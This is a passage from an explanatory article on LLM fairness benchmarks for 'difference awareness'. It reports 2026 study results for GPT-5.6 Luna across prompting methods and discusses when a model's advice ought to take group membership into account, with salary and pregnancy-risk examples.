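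Newer models have similar difficulties. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested ten models on the four benchmarks that involve value judgments. They suggest that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. To discourage this, they had the models decide whether group membership mattered before answering each question. The table shows the difference awareness scores of GPT-5.6 Luna. Guessing would score about 33%.

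| Subject | Asked directly | Asked to reconsider | Asked in two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions about people | 17% | 1% | 42% |
| Offensive statements | 27% | 12% | 44% |
| Affirmative action in jobs | 77% | 25% | 90% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% | 12% | 56% |

The middle column averages results over three prompts, two of which told the model to avoid bias or stereotypes. With the two-step method, the model also distinguished between groups when it should not have, so its overall accuracy fell from 60% to 52% on affirmative action and from 68% to 61% on cultural appropriation.

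These scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026), Gemma 2's difference awareness on affirmative action ranged from 0.02 to 0.83 across 22 versions of the prompt. Extra training may help. *DART* (2026) raised accuracy from 39% to 69%, but it also found that gains in accuracy can come with more harmful explanations.

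A low score does not always mean a model has made a mistake. The question about the hijab has a legal answer, but another asks whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts. The benchmark counts "yes" as correct because Black Americans are underrepresented in that job. Someone could know this and still oppose affirmative action. Wang and colleagues accept that people may reject the values behind some of their benchmarks, and advise against averaging the scores.

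### When to ignore the group

Equal treatment prevents many familiar kinds of discrimination, but even when groups really differ, whether it is the right default depends on what the model has to decide.

Suppose a man and a woman with identical records apply for the same job, in an occupation where men earn $62,000 on average and women $58,000. A model would probably guess their current salaries more accurately if it used their sex. But the employer wants to know what to offer them. They would do the job equally well, so the pay gap is no reason to offer the woman $4,000 less, and doing so would carry the gap into her next job. The model should ignore sex and suggest the same salary for both.

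Suppose the same two people ask the model about a medicine that works well for their skin condition but can seriously harm a fetus. Recommending it to both without further questions may endanger a pregnancy, while warning both against it would deny the man a good treatment. The model should ask the woman whether she is or could become pregnant, which it does not need to ask the man. If she cannot become pregnant, she should get the same advice as he does, because the difference in risk comes from pregnancy. Yet an audit that changed only the name and required identical replies would count the extra question as bias.
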